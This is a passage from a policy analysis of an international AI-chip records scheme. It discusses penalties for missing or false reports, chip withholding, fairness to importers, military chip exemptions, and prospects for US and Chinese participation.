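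The annual reports under the ozone treaty had not revealed the illegal production of CFC-11. Scientists found it because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Compute leaves no comparable trace. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas AI developers have no substitute for compute. But a records scheme would require much less than the treaty did, because nobody would have to give up any chips.

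### Responses to late, missing and false reports

A compute scheme could use a similar ladder of responses. The steps below are original analysis.

| Response | When it fits | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | A late report or a figure that doesn't match | Secretariat |
| Staff, software or money | An authority that can't produce the figures | Secretariat, with members' contributions |
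| Public notice | No useful answer after repeated requests | Expert committee |
| Loss of privileges | Repeated gaps, or a falsehood the government won't correct | Meeting of member governments |
| Withheld chips | A long refusal to correct serious falsehoods | Governments that control chip supply, under their own laws |

A report will often be late for an ordinary reason, such as too few staff. If a country with 5,000 AI chips has only one official to count them, hiring a second might improve its figures, but a public reprimand won't. Trager and colleagues describe how the international aviation body responded when a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the problem was eventually resolved.

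If a report never arrives, the secretariat should publish the country's total as "unknown", because a blank or a zero could mislead readers into thinking the country had no chips. A false report needs more care, because the government may have unknowingly passed on a company's lie. The national authority can fine the company. The committee should find out whether the government corrected the figure and investigated once it learned of the problem.

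A country that breaches the rules could lose its vote, its seat on the committee and its access to other members' summaries. Losing that access is probably the most useful penalty, since a government that hides its own figures has little claim to see everyone else's. This penalty would matter less to a country with good intelligence services.

Only a few governments could withhold chips. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the main countries in the supply chain. He argues that withholding chips would be effective because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. Suppose two companies start with equal computing power, and one then quadruples its total each year while the other can't buy more. After one year the second company has a quarter as much as the first, and after two years a sixteenth. The second company could still do a lot of damage with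 the chips it already owned.

Withholding chips would also hurt hospitals, universities and ordinary companies in the country concerned, so suppliers should still allow small orders. The threat of withholding chips would deter cheating only if honest reporting brought better treatment. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for access to chips but not sufficient, since exporters have other reasons to refuse a sale. A government that filed perfect reports and still couldn't buy chips might stop filing them. Supplying countries could promise a specific benefit in advance, such as a decision within 30 days on any export licence for a country with clean reports.

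Nobody on this list could withhold chips from the United States. In a different context, Belfield imagines American allies keeping their chip industry, talent and energy for a joint AI project of their own, but he doubts that East Asian governments could risk the dispute, because they rely on the United States for defence. Withholding chips, the last step of the ladder, would therefore work against most members but not against the United States, which has the most compute.

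Scher and colleagues propose much stronger responses. An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then call for sanctions, recommend "protective actions" or demand that the country give up hardware, and the draft says self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Those measures make sense only if the breach could lead to a catastrophe. A missing quarterly summary is not evidence of such a danger, and a light scheme that treated it as a threat would quickly lose members.

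### Fairness to importing countries

Countries that buy chips may see the scheme as a way for the sellers to supervise them. Belfield expects the objection often made to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent limits on their access.

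The objection is hard to answer if only imports are counted. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and many of their chips stay in the United States once they reach a data centre there. At present the American government asks for more information about a data centre in Malaysia than about one in Ohio. A fair scheme has to cover chips in the United States on the same terms as chips abroad.

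The two-country council in the institute's draft could act quickly, but every other government would have to accept limits it had little part in setting. Trager and colleagues would give more voting weight to the countries with the most advanced AI industries while keeping seats for others. They mention that the IAEA's board reserves seats for the leading nuclear countries. A records committee needs less political power than either body, so it could have a broader membership.

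The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet its early limits. A compute scheme could instead excuse countries with few chips from quarterly reports and have them report only imports, re-exports and disposals. It shouldn't excuse them completely, because smugglers could then order chips through those countries.

### Military chips

Governments are unlikely to describe their military computing to an international committee. Trager and colleagues leave out AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They expect military agreements to take longer and think the serious risks will appear first in the private sector. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover military models. Scher and colleagues cover them but would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

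If military chips were completely exempt, a government could take over a commercial cluster, call it a defence project and remove it from the reports. One possible compromise is to report only the total number of military chips, not their location or purpose. Suppose suppliers' records show that 500,000 H100s have entered a country, and the civilian authority accounts for 440,000. If the government declares the other 60,000 as military, its neighbours don't learn what those chips do, but they can calculate that the chips could perform at most about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of training at 40% utilisation.

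Some governments would refuse even this. The secretariat could then publicly list the 60,000 chips as unaccounted for. That wouldn't show whether they were in a military laboratory or on the black market, but it would make clear that the civilian figure doesn't cover the whole stock.

### Would the United States and China join?

Scholefield and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential to an effective treaty. Belfield thinks an agency of the United States and its allies is more likely, because of the rivalry between the two countries, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could still set standards and track its members' chips, but it would do much less to reassure rivals, since its members already have the least to fear from one another.

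The American government has been hostile to international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later the White House chose a voluntary accord with AI companies, and no federal law requires them to report training compute. The government would therefore need new rules or the companies' cooperation to complete the summary described above. Washington might accept a secretariat that only compares national figures more easily than an agency with inspectors, but that is a guess.

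China has shown more interest in international institutions and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. But China would still have strong reasons to avoid an honest count of its chips, because a true total would probably confirm the scale of chip smuggling and help American investigators look for the suppliers. An understated total would undermine the scheme from the start. Members might have to agree not to penalize anyone over chips listed in the first declaration, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept that.

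The threat to withhold chips also has little force against a country that already can't buy the best ones. Better access could serve as a reward instead. Belfield argues that his chip agreement would at least offer China a way to get the restrictions loosened by giving verifiable assurances. American lawmakers, however, have introduced bills to tighten control over chips and remote access.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Either government could also use the incident channel to ask about a missing chip shipment, but the answer would be of little use unless both were counting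 their chips. As a modest first step, each could give the other one confidential figure, such as its total stock of AI chips, and explain how it arrived at the number.

Other countries could begin without them, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might start and admit others later. If the group included Taiwan and South Korea, it would have records from the factories that make most advanced processors and much of their memory. It could use those records to estimate how many chips American companies were buying, even if the United States stayed out. But Taiwan depends on American protection, so it would be unlikely to share its largest customers' orders if the United States objected.
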